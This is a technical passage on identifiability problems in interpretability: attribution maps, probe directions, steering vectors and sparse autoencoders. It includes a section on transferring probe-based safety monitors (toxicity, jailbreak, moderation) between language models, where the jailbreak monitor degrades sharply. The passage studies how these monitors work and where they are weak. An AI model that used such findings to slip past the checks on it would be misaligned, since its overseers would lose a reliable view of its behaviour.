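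The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the feature can vary within some range around the input and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Now take any two local behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the score. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right about models of the first kind, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

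$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the score alone can improve on that trade-off.

This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce networks like model B. To test the methods on trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10 per cent of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image test was harsher than ordinary use of heat maps because it treated single pixels as features, whereas people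 look at regions.

The theorem does not rule out every use of these methods. If the model is linear, they all recover its behaviour. For small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably separates features that affect the output from those that don't, because a derivative measures the effect of small changes. The user can also skip the attribution and query the model directly. For ten features, with a limit on how steep the model can be, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90 per cent of cases where a 5 per cent change in the features moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a watermark of ten pixels but not for a whole photograph.

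The theorem is also consistent with the scores being correct by their own definition. A score of 1 for income correctly describes the difference between this applicant and the baseline, but it is unreliable for advising her on her next pay rise.

### What smoothing changes

The most common remedy for unstable gradients is to average them over a neighbourhood, as SmoothGrad does. With random noise $u$, the average gradient is the gradient of an averaged network:

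$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla f(x + u)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[f(x + u)\big]$$

Averaging over normal noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 shrinks the ripple by a factor of more than $10^{21}$, and the slope returns to 3. Averaging doesn't remove a function $g$ added to every logit if $g$ is smooth.

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.1 turns the two opposite maps into (0.503, 0.497) and (0.497, 0.503). The smoothed maps are stable and correctly show that both pixels matter in the neighbourhood. However, at the input (0.501, 0.500), darkening the second pixel has no effect on the output, yet the smoothed map gives that pixel almost half the importance. The smoothed map describes the network averaged over noisy inputs, and this average depends on the noise level, so an auditor would be wrong to read it as a map of the original network at that point.

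Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network instead, replacing each ReLU with a gently curved softplus before computing the saliency map. This takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each. They prove that the two methods are equivalent for a network with one layer, and find that they produce similar-looking maps for deeper networks. Both methods make maps harder to manipulate, but the softplus map is the gradient of the modified network, not the original. Lim and colleagues derive a related tradeoff for maps fitted to a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Their analysis links greater robustness to simpler maps, and simpler maps to lower accuracy.

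Recent measurements show how much the choice of yardstick matters. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method, ERIG, that follows the path from baseline to image and divides each change in the score among the pixels. If $g_i$ is the slope for pixel $i$, its share is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

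A larger $\tau$ makes the shares more even and the map more stable. At the extreme, every pixel gets the same share and the map doesn't show which pixels matter, so the chosen value, $\tau = 3$, is a compromise.

The experiment compared maps before and after 50 random changes to each of 100 images. In the table, relative change is the largest percentage change in the map divided by the percentage change in the image. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence returns as pixels reappear in the order the map ranks them, so a higher score is better. The three networks are image transformers.

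| Method | Relative change: ViT-Base | EVA-02 | DeiT3 | Insertion score: ViT-Base | EVA-02 | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 20.6 | 134.2 | 42.1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 12.5 | 16.8 | 40.3 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| ERIG | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

SmoothGrad was more stable than integrated gradients on all three networks but ranked the pixels less well. The two methods differ in more than smoothing, so this gap doesn't show exactly how much smoothing worsens the ranking. On another network, ResNet101, which is an older design, SmoothGrad was less stable than integrated gradients, at 102.3 against 30.3.

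Myana and colleagues report that ERIG is about 55 times as stable as the next-best method on average. That average includes two measures that don't adjust for the size of the map's values. These measures favor ERIG because it spreads the total over all the pixels, so its values and any changes in them are small. On the relative measure, ERIG is still more stable than the next-best method in its inventors' own tests, but only by a factor of 1.4 to about 13 across six networks.

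None of these measures distinguishes a fragile map from a fragile network. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes variants that might help. They divide the change in the map by the change in the network's logits or internal representations instead of the change in the input. A change in the map is harder to attribute to the network when the logits and activations barely change.

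For language models, an analyst has more to decide before measuring stability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the possible scores, including the logit of one token, the probability of a whole answer and whether the answer is correct. The unit of input could be a token, a sentence or a retrieved document. A small change is also harder to define, because words can't be varied continuously the way a pixel's brightness can. The gradient describes the effect of small changes to a token's vector, but most of the resulting vectors don't correspond to any word.

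### Training networks to have stable gradients

If the network itself is fragile, developers can penalize the size of the gradient during training or train on images with small disruptive changes. Networks trained in these ways often have gradients that outline the object much more clearly. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation for this in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*

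Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the researchers treat them as a thin curved surface, or manifold, within that larger space. Training data lie on this surface, so ordinary training does little to control how the network responds to changes that leave it. A gradient includes slopes in those directions too. For small random changes $u$, with $u_{\text{off}}$ the part that leaves the surface,

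$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}$$

A network that responds little to unnatural changes therefore has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface, and vice versa.

The regression with two identical inputs is a small example of this. All its data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) give the same predictions. The part of each gradient along the line is (1, 1). The perpendicular parts are (1, −1), (0, 0) and (4, −4), and no data on the line can determine them. A penalty on the gradient removes the perpendicular part and leaves (1, 1).

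Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers with increasing amounts of robust training. At first the networks became less sensitive to changes that moved an image off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed nearly the same. Their gradients also came to resemble those of an image generator, which served as a stand-in for an ideal classifier's. With still more robust training, the networks stopped responding to natural differences between images, their accuracy fell, and their gradients resembled the generator's less. The researchers have not rigorously proved that robust training produces this effect. They also expect it to be of little use where the background helps to predict the label, because even an ideal classifier's gradient would then highlight much of the picture.

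Resemblance to an image generator measures appearance, and the randomised-weight tests showed that a picture can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Unlike a smoothed map, these gradients are at least exact derivatives of the network in use. But an auditor can't apply the remedy to a finished network, because retraining it would produce a different network to explain.

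The penalty also leads to (1, 1), because it favors small weights as the minimum-norm solver does, even though the target depended only on the first input. A network with those weights does respond to both inputs, so its map is stable and describes the network correctly. But the map would mislead anyone who used it to learn how the target was produced.

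## Probes and steering vectors: whether the direction is unique

The problem of duplicated inputs can also arise inside a network. Suppose two entries of an activation are both 1 when a chatbot is about to refuse a request, and both 0 otherwise. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all detect refusal perfectly. An analyst can tell from these activations that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not which direction carries it.

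Decodability and direction are different estimands. If $y = 1$ marks a refusal, the best accuracy any linear probe could reach is

$$A^* = \max_{w,\,b}\; \Pr\big[\,w\cdot h + b > 0 \ \text{ exactly when } \ y = 1\,\big]$$

A maximum has only one value, and testing a good probe on new prompts gives a lower bound for it. But many different directions $w$ may reach that maximum. Joshi and colleagues advise changing the activations along each candidate direction to find out which one, if any, the model uses.

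### Accuracy that comes from the probe

An older worry about probes concerned decodability itself. A flexible probe might learn the task from its training labels and owe little to the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No network could have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Its selectivity is

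$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly better at identifying parts of speech than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, so judging by accuracy alone could have led to choosing the wrong layer. Linear probes were as accurate as small neural networks on this task and more selective.

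*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible program memorises each word's label.

Researchers still use this kind of control, and now design it to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes in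 the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

These checks limit how much of the accuracy can come from the probe, but they don't select a direction. In the refusal example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would do equally well on any control task.

### Why a convex loss leaves the direction open

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, has a convex loss, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Different optimisers can still find different probes, because a convex loss can have many minima or none at all.

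Suppose every refusal has the activation (3, 1), every other prompt has (−3, −1), and the probe has no offset. The loss on each example is then

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(-(3w_1 + w_2))\big)$$

For $w = (1, 1)$ this is 0.018. Doubling the weights reduces it to 0.0003, and each further doubling reduces it more, so no finite weights minimize it. The same happens with any direction for which $3w_1 + w_2$ is positive, which is half of all directions.

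The probe's direction therefore depends on the optimiser. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves along (3, 1) at every step, because every gradient is a multiple of that vector. Adam, which evens out step sizes across weights, moves along (1, 1). The two directions are 27 degrees apart. Both programs are deterministic, and both probes classify every example correctly.

The example follows a general pattern. With labels $y_i$ of 1 and −1, gradient descent and Adam tend towards the solutions of two different problems:

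$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert_2 \le 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(w\cdot h_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\lVert w\rVert_\infty \le 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(w\cdot h_i)$$

Both problems maximise the margin, the score of the example closest to the boundary. The left-hand one limits the length of $w$, and the right-hand one limits its largest entry. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the result for gradient descent in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) contains the corresponding proof for Adam.

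In practice, a probe rarely reaches either solution. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that with a fixed step size the gap shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the gap left after a thousand steps therefore takes about a million steps in total. The direction thus also depends on when the analyst stops training.

Even "trained with Adam" does not fully specify which direction a probe finds. Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch, to avoid dividing by zero. With $\epsilon = 0$ it tends to the max-norm solution, but with any positive $\epsilon$ it eventually turns towards the gradient-descent solution. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that if the step size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent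 after a number of steps that grows with the square of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Turning the probe a fixed amount towards the gradient-descent solution takes far more steps, a number that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. Their analysis assumes that Adam uses all the data at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that with one example per step, Adam can end at the gradient-descent solution on some datasets.

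Probes on real networks often meet these conditions. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building", on the image network ResNet50. Each probe had far more activation entries than its 100 training images, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable. Training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually gave weights that clustered around zero, while Adam tended to give weights in two clusters. The two clusters fit the theory, since a limit on the largest entry favours many weights of the same size with either sign. The comparison covers only the distributions of the weights, so it doesn't give the angle between the SGD and Adam directions.

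Because Adam's steps depend on the network's coordinates, a rewrite that leaves every output unchanged can also change the probe direction an auditor reports.

Adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ to the loss gives it exactly one minimum, which any optimiser will find if it runs for long enough. But the analyst chose the penalty, just as she chose the minimum-norm rule for the duplicated inputs, and neither choice is evidence about which direction the network uses.

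### When probes agree and when they don't

Probes trained by different methods can also have nearly the same direction. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, studied an image network trained to recognise individual gorillas in the wild. They trained probes to predict a gorilla's sex from the network's activations, using penalised logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), whose training objective directly favours a large margin. In the second half of the network, the two directions almost coincided. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on gorillas that were in neither the probes' nor the network's training data. Varying the strength of the logistic regression penalty changed the AUROC by only 0.008 on average in those layers.

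The study had tens of thousands of images and only 768 numbers per activation, so the data restricted the direction much more than the 100 images per concept did for ResNet50. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because logistic regression with a weak penalty approaches the maximum-margin direction on separable data. The gorilla training data were separable, so the two methods were solving nearly the same problem. A less closely related method, the difference between the average male and average female activations, reached only 0.77.

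*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks that solve puzzles. It reports that directions for the same target agreed only partly across seeds, with an average agreement of about 0.71. On mazes, several probes were 78 to 85 per cent accurate but had unstable directions.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested whether a probe can detect a concept accurately without being trained on examples of it. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 pictures without horses that it had wrongly marked as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from other pictures without horses. Across all 148 concepts, probes trained on such mistakes detected the concept with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with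 0.44 for the directions of "sink" and "toilet".

The 0.62 partly reflects the experiment's design, because the first probe selected the pictures that trained the second. The 74 per cent is harder to dismiss, and it means that background features correlated with a concept can account for much of a probe's success. For example, the ordinary probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, while a probe trained to match the outlines of cars responded to shiny metal.

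An intervention doesn't always show which direction is right. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested "dog" directions from several methods, a small step along each one raised the network's probabilities for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would suggest no connection. When Nolting and colleagues added their sex direction to a middle layer, 24 per cent of pictures switched from matching a gorilla of the same sex to matching one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4 per cent for random directions. This is good evidence that the direction affects the network, but a direction 30 degrees away might pass the same test, because it would keep 87 per cent of its length along the original.

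### Reading a property and moving it

The poor result for the difference in means doesn't make it a wrong direction, because it answers another question. Suppose an activation is

$$h = (y + n,\; n)$$

where $y$ is 1 for male and −1 for female, and $n$ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe has $w = (1, -1)$, which cancels the noise and is always right. The average activations for the two sexes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along (1, 0), and a probe in that direction is right only 84 per cent of the time. Yet (1, 0) is exactly how the activation moves when sex changes and everything else stays the same. Both directions are unique here, and they are 45 degrees apart. An analyst who wants to detect the property should use the first, while one who wants to change only that property should add the second.

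Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measure a related asymmetry. They predict properties from activations, as an ordinary probe does, but also predict activations from properties and calculate the share of the activations' variance this explains. In a simulation with two known properties, about 100 outputs were enough for probes to work nearly perfectly on a network with random weights. At a width of 1,024, probes were essentially perfect on the random network and on two trained ones, but the properties explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the random network and 78 or 99 per cent in the trained ones, depending on whether training penalised large weights. The six pretrained image networks they tested fell between the random case and one where the properties dominate. A low share doesn't prove that a property is unimportant,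 since a network could store it along a curve, which this linear measure would miss.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap between detecting a property and changing it, this time in language models. The researchers labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most of the features they found, mainly with SAEs, were sensitive to only one of these properties, but steering a feature often changed several.

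### What equal outputs imply about two networks

So far the network has stayed fixed. A monitoring team may also want to know whether a direction found in one network has a counterpart in another that behaves the same way. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, answer this for the final layer. Let $h(x)$ be the last hidden activation for input $x$, and let a matrix $W$ turn it into logits. A second network has $h'(x)$ and $W'$. If

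$$W'h'(x) = Wh(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

then there is exactly one invertible matrix $G$ such that

$$h'(x) = G\,h(x), \qquad W' = WG^{-1}$$

The theorem requires both networks to have the same width $d$, the activations $h(x)$ to span all $d$ dimensions, and both readout matrices to have rank $d$. The proof is short. Because $W'$ has full rank, we can solve the equation for $h'$:

$$h'(x) = (W'^\top W')^{-1}W'^\top W\,h(x)$$

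The matrix in front of $h(x)$ must be $G$, because the activations span the whole space and a linear map is determined by its values on a spanning set.

If the two networks have equal probabilities instead of equal logits, the relation between the activations still holds under a slightly stronger condition, but all the readout vectors may shift by a common vector. This shift is a special case of the freedom that made saliency maps of logits arbitrary. If the logits differ by a root-mean-square gap of at most $\varepsilon$, the corresponding error in $h' \approx Gh$ is at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $W'$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the bound is 10, which may be too loose to be useful.

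For probes, the theorem keeps decodability and gives up direction. If $w$ detects refusal in the first network, then $G^{-\top}w$ gives exactly the same scores in the second:

$$(G^{-\top}w)\cdot h'(x) = w\cdot G^{-1}Gh(x) = w\cdot h(x)$$

But a suitable $G$ can turn any nonzero direction into any other, so the two probes could have any cosine similarity. Nolting and colleagues found such cosines hard to interpret. In their study, the last-layer sex directions before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of about 0.25, although sex remained about as easy to detect. They therefore also tested each probe on the other network, which worked well except near the output. The theorem does not cover this comparison, because fine-tuning changed the outputs. It also does not cover the middle layers, where many researchers place their probes.

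### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor then ask which families of probes don't depend on the choice of coordinates. They require that if a probe belongs to the family, so does the same probe after any invertible linear map and shift of the activations. The family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning its members are the weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. The only such families are the zero function alone and, for each degree, the set of all polynomials up to that degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of entries.

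A polynomial works because replacing $h$ by $ah + b$ in $h^2$ gives $a^2h^2 + 2abh + b^2$, which is still quadratic. A sine doesn't work because a family that contains $\sin(h)$ would also have to contain $\sin(2h)$, $\sin(3h)$ and so on, and no finite list of functions can produce them all.

The result depends on this definition of a simple probe. A small neural network with a fixed number of hidden units also keeps its form under a change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb the change. It falls outside the theorem only because the sum of two such networks may need more units. The low-rank quadratic probes that Lee and Kondor use in their experiments don't form a linear space either. Their result supports linear and quadratic probes as natural choices, but it doesn't rule out all other kinds.

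A quadratic probe can find properties that a linear one misses. In a test where two hidden signs were either equal or different, linear probes were right 50 per cent of the time and quadratic probes 100 per cent. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

### Moving a monitor to another model

To move a monitor between real models, Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and kept only the part of each activation that affects at least one probe's output. They ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen and a second model, then fitted a linear map from the second model's activations to that part of Qwen's. The probes could then run on the second model without new labels. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B, which comes from another company, and for a control with random weights.

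| Monitor | Qwen-7B (original) | Mistral-7B | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most monitors were almost as reliable on the new model, but the jailbreak monitor was far less reliable. The two models don't have equal outputs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these monitors will transfer, and each one needs its own test.

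Lee and Kondor also tried mapping the whole activation. In a separate test on Mistral, a monitor for privacy violations that was not used to build the map reached 0.929 with the full map and only 0.677 with the restricted one. They prefer the restricted map because an analyst can calculate beforehand, without labels, how much of a new probe lies in the part it covers, which was 1.4 per cent for privacy violations. The calculation is a useful warning, but the full map worked better here, so an analyst with enough labels to test the full map would have good reason to use it.

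### The case against unique steering vectors

A steering vector has a direction too, and people often take it to be the model's representation of a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors would steer equally well. If $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ its strength, the change in the logits is approximately

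$$\text{logits}(h + \alpha v) - \text{logits}(h) \approx \alpha Jv$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every entry of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, it lies in the null space of $J$, and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ then leaves the effect of steering unchanged, at least for small strengths.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get $v$. They then added a random vector of length 1 at a right angle to $v$ and used a classifier to score the resulting texts for the trait. They measured the difference in scores with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted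 anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

They also extracted a second vector for each trait, the direction in which the activations varied most. This vector's cosine similarity with $v$ ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but Cohen's $d$ between the two vectors' effects never exceeded about 0.25. For the pair with a similarity of −0.54, which steered sentiment in Llama, $d$ was 0.19.

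### Does the evidence support the null space?

The algebra is correct, but it applies only if $J$ has a nontrivial null space. The shape of $J$ doesn't guarantee one, because $J$ has a row for each of tens of thousands of tokens and a column for each of only a few thousand activation entries, so its rank can equal its number of columns. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely on the effective rank being lower in practice.

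One null direction comes from the architecture. Both models apply RMSNorm before the readout, so a change that only lengthens the final activation barely affects the logits. But the middle-layer change that produces this lengthening generally differs from prompt to prompt. Their definition of equivalent vectors requires the same outputs on every prompt, so $v_0$ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt at once.

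Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from activations instead of from $J$. They collected activations from 200 prompts and found noticeable variation along about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can span at most 200 directions, so the activations would show no variation along most directions in any network of this width. A direction can also affect the network's output even if the activations don't vary along it. In the regression with duplicated inputs, the data never vary along (1, −1), but moving in that direction changes the output of the true rule, $2x_1$. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the space they estimate from activations is the same as the null space of $J$.

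The size of the added vector relative to $v$ also matters. If $v$ has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, so similar behaviour is unsurprising. If $v$ has length 1, the same addition turns it by 45 degrees. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of $v$, so the reader can't tell which case the test resembles.

A further experiment avoids this problem by adding perpendicular vectors as long as $v$ and comparing logits directly. Adding a null direction would leave the logits unchanged, but these vectors moved them 54 to 84 per cent as far as steering with $v$ did in Llama, and 85 to 105 per cent as far in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the logits moved further when $v was replaced with a random vector of the same length, and that the ratio of the first distance to the second was 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing $v$ changes the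 activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as adding to it, so we should expect a ratio near 0.71 even if the network responded equally to every direction. Qwen's ratios were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73.

A small Cohen's $d$ doesn't establish equivalence either. With 100 prompts in each of two independent groups, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.14. Two identical treatments would give an average absolute $d$ of 0.11 by chance, close to the reported values, so the results are compatible with no difference. But a single measurement of 0.12 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.40, so it is also compatible with a difference well above the threshold. To claim equivalence, an analyst needs a confidence interval entirely within the chosen limits. The analyst also needs to know how far steering moved the score, since two vectors that barely affect a trait will always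 produce similar scores.

The pair with a cosine of −0.54 is hard to reconcile with the null-space argument. If every component perpendicular to $v$ were inert, a second vector of the same length would have −0.54 times the effect of $v$, pushing sentiment the other way. Similar scores suggest either that steering barely changed them or that the perpendicular component had a large effect. The second vector's sign is also arbitrary, because a direction of greatest variation can point either way, and reversing the vector would reverse its first-order effect.

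In a test across different kinds of prompt, Cohen's $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits. However, noisier scores should make $d$ smaller for a given gap between the averages, because $d$ is that gap divided by the standard deviation.

A weaker version of their conclusion holds without any null space in $J$. Suppose the only evidence is the average score for one trait. For small strengths, steering changes that average by $\alpha\, g\cdot v$, where $g$ is its gradient with respect to the activation, averaged over the prompts. Every vector with the same value of $g\cdot v$ changes the average by the same amount, which leaves 4,095 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions free. Comparing all the logits on many prompts could rule out most of those vectors. The average difference in activations between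 two sets of prompts is a well-defined vector, and using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of it. But a good score on the trait doesn't show that this vector is the model's representation of honesty or formality.

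## Dictionary learning: whether the features are unique

Training a probe means finding one direction for a property chosen in advance. An SAE must learn thousands of directions without labels and select the few that make up each activation. Its dictionary of directions might not be unique, and the codes (the list of coefficients for each activation) might not be unique either.

### One activation with several codes

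Take three dictionary entries, which mathematicians call atoms, in a plane:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = (0, 1), \qquad a_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1)$$

With at most two atoms per code, there are three ways to write the activation (2, 1):

$$(2, 1) = 2a_1 + a_2 = a_1 + \sqrt 2\, a_3 = 2\sqrt 2\, a_3 - a_2$$

An SAE with ReLU can't use $2\sqrt 2\, a_3 - a_2$, because its coefficients can't be negative. The other two codes both reconstruct the activation exactly, so a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, has the same loss with either. A penalty on absolute values favours $a_1 + \sqrt 2\, a_3$, whose coefficients add up to about 2.41, over $2a_1 + a_2$, whose coefficients add up to 3. It does so even if the network computed the activation as $2a_1 + a_2$. Like the minimum-norm rule for duplicated inputs, the penalty gives a unique answer by adding an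 assumption.

With only one atom per code, the ambiguity disappears. The activation (3, 0), for example, can only be $3a_1$.

The general condition for unique codes depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Here the spark is 3, because $a_1 + a_2 - \sqrt 2\, a_3 = 0$ and no two of the atoms are parallel. Suppose $z$ and $z'$ are codes for the same activation, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. So all codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries are unique exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. In this example, that holds for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$.

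Nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary in practice, because there are too many subsets to check. Coherence, written $\mu$, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms, and codes are unique if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

This condition is too strict for typical SAEs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active latents per activation. That many atoms in 768 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.0325, so the condition can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active latents. Yet if the atoms pointed in random directions, the spark would almost certainly be 769, and codes with up to 384 active latents would be unique.

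The spark condition assumes perfect reconstruction, and SAEs always leave some error. The restricted isometry property allows for this. It requires, for every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, that

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

If two codes each rebuild an activation to within a distance $\varepsilon$, their reconstructions differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so

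$$\lVert z - z'\rVert \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the codes differ by at most 0.28. But if two atoms are only about 6 degrees apart, $\delta$ is at least 0.995 and the bound rises to 2.8, so it allows very different codes even when the error is small.

### When the dictionary is unique as well

To learn the dictionary too, the analyst needs data in which the atoms appear in varied combinations. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ always occurred together in equal amounts, every activation would be a multiple of (1, 1). Then $a_3$ alone would explain all of them, and the analyst could never separate $a_1$ from $a_2$ by collecting more data of the same kind.

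Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem about how much variety is enough. For a dictionary of $N$ atoms, there is a set of

$$k\binom{N}{k}^2$$

codes that settles the question. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both rebuild the resulting activations exactly, using at most $k$ atoms each time, they are the same up to order and scale. Both ambiguities are harmless, and fixing every atom's length at one removes the freedom of scale, apart from the sign.

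Song and colleagues argue that a TopK SAE meets the theorem's conditions if it has no reconstruction error on such data and its encoder recovers each code from the SAE's own reconstruction. For 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents, the theorem's guarantee requires a number of codes that is 195 digits long, while Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million activations. But much less data can be enough. In a simulation with 16 features and three active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 codes, although the formula gives 940,800.

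The requirement of no error is harder to dismiss, since no SAE trained on a language model meets it. Training also has to find the best dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the dependence on seeds to the many local minima in the SAE's loss. Two runs can end in different minima even if the best dictionary is unique.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives another uniqueness result, for extreme sparsity. It studies a simplified SAE with no penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the activation has only two coordinates, and the last two features point in opposite directions. These two partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first and misses the third.

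Cui and colleagues prove that this problem disappears as the probability that a feature is active approaches zero. The best SAE then recovers every feature, and if it has as many latents as there are features, it is unique up to order. The proof assumes that no two features have a positive inner product, which rules out pairs like $a_1$ and $a_3$. The intuition comes from the one-atom case, since features that are almost never active are almost never active together. Real SAEs are far from this limit because dozens of latents are active on each token.

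### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

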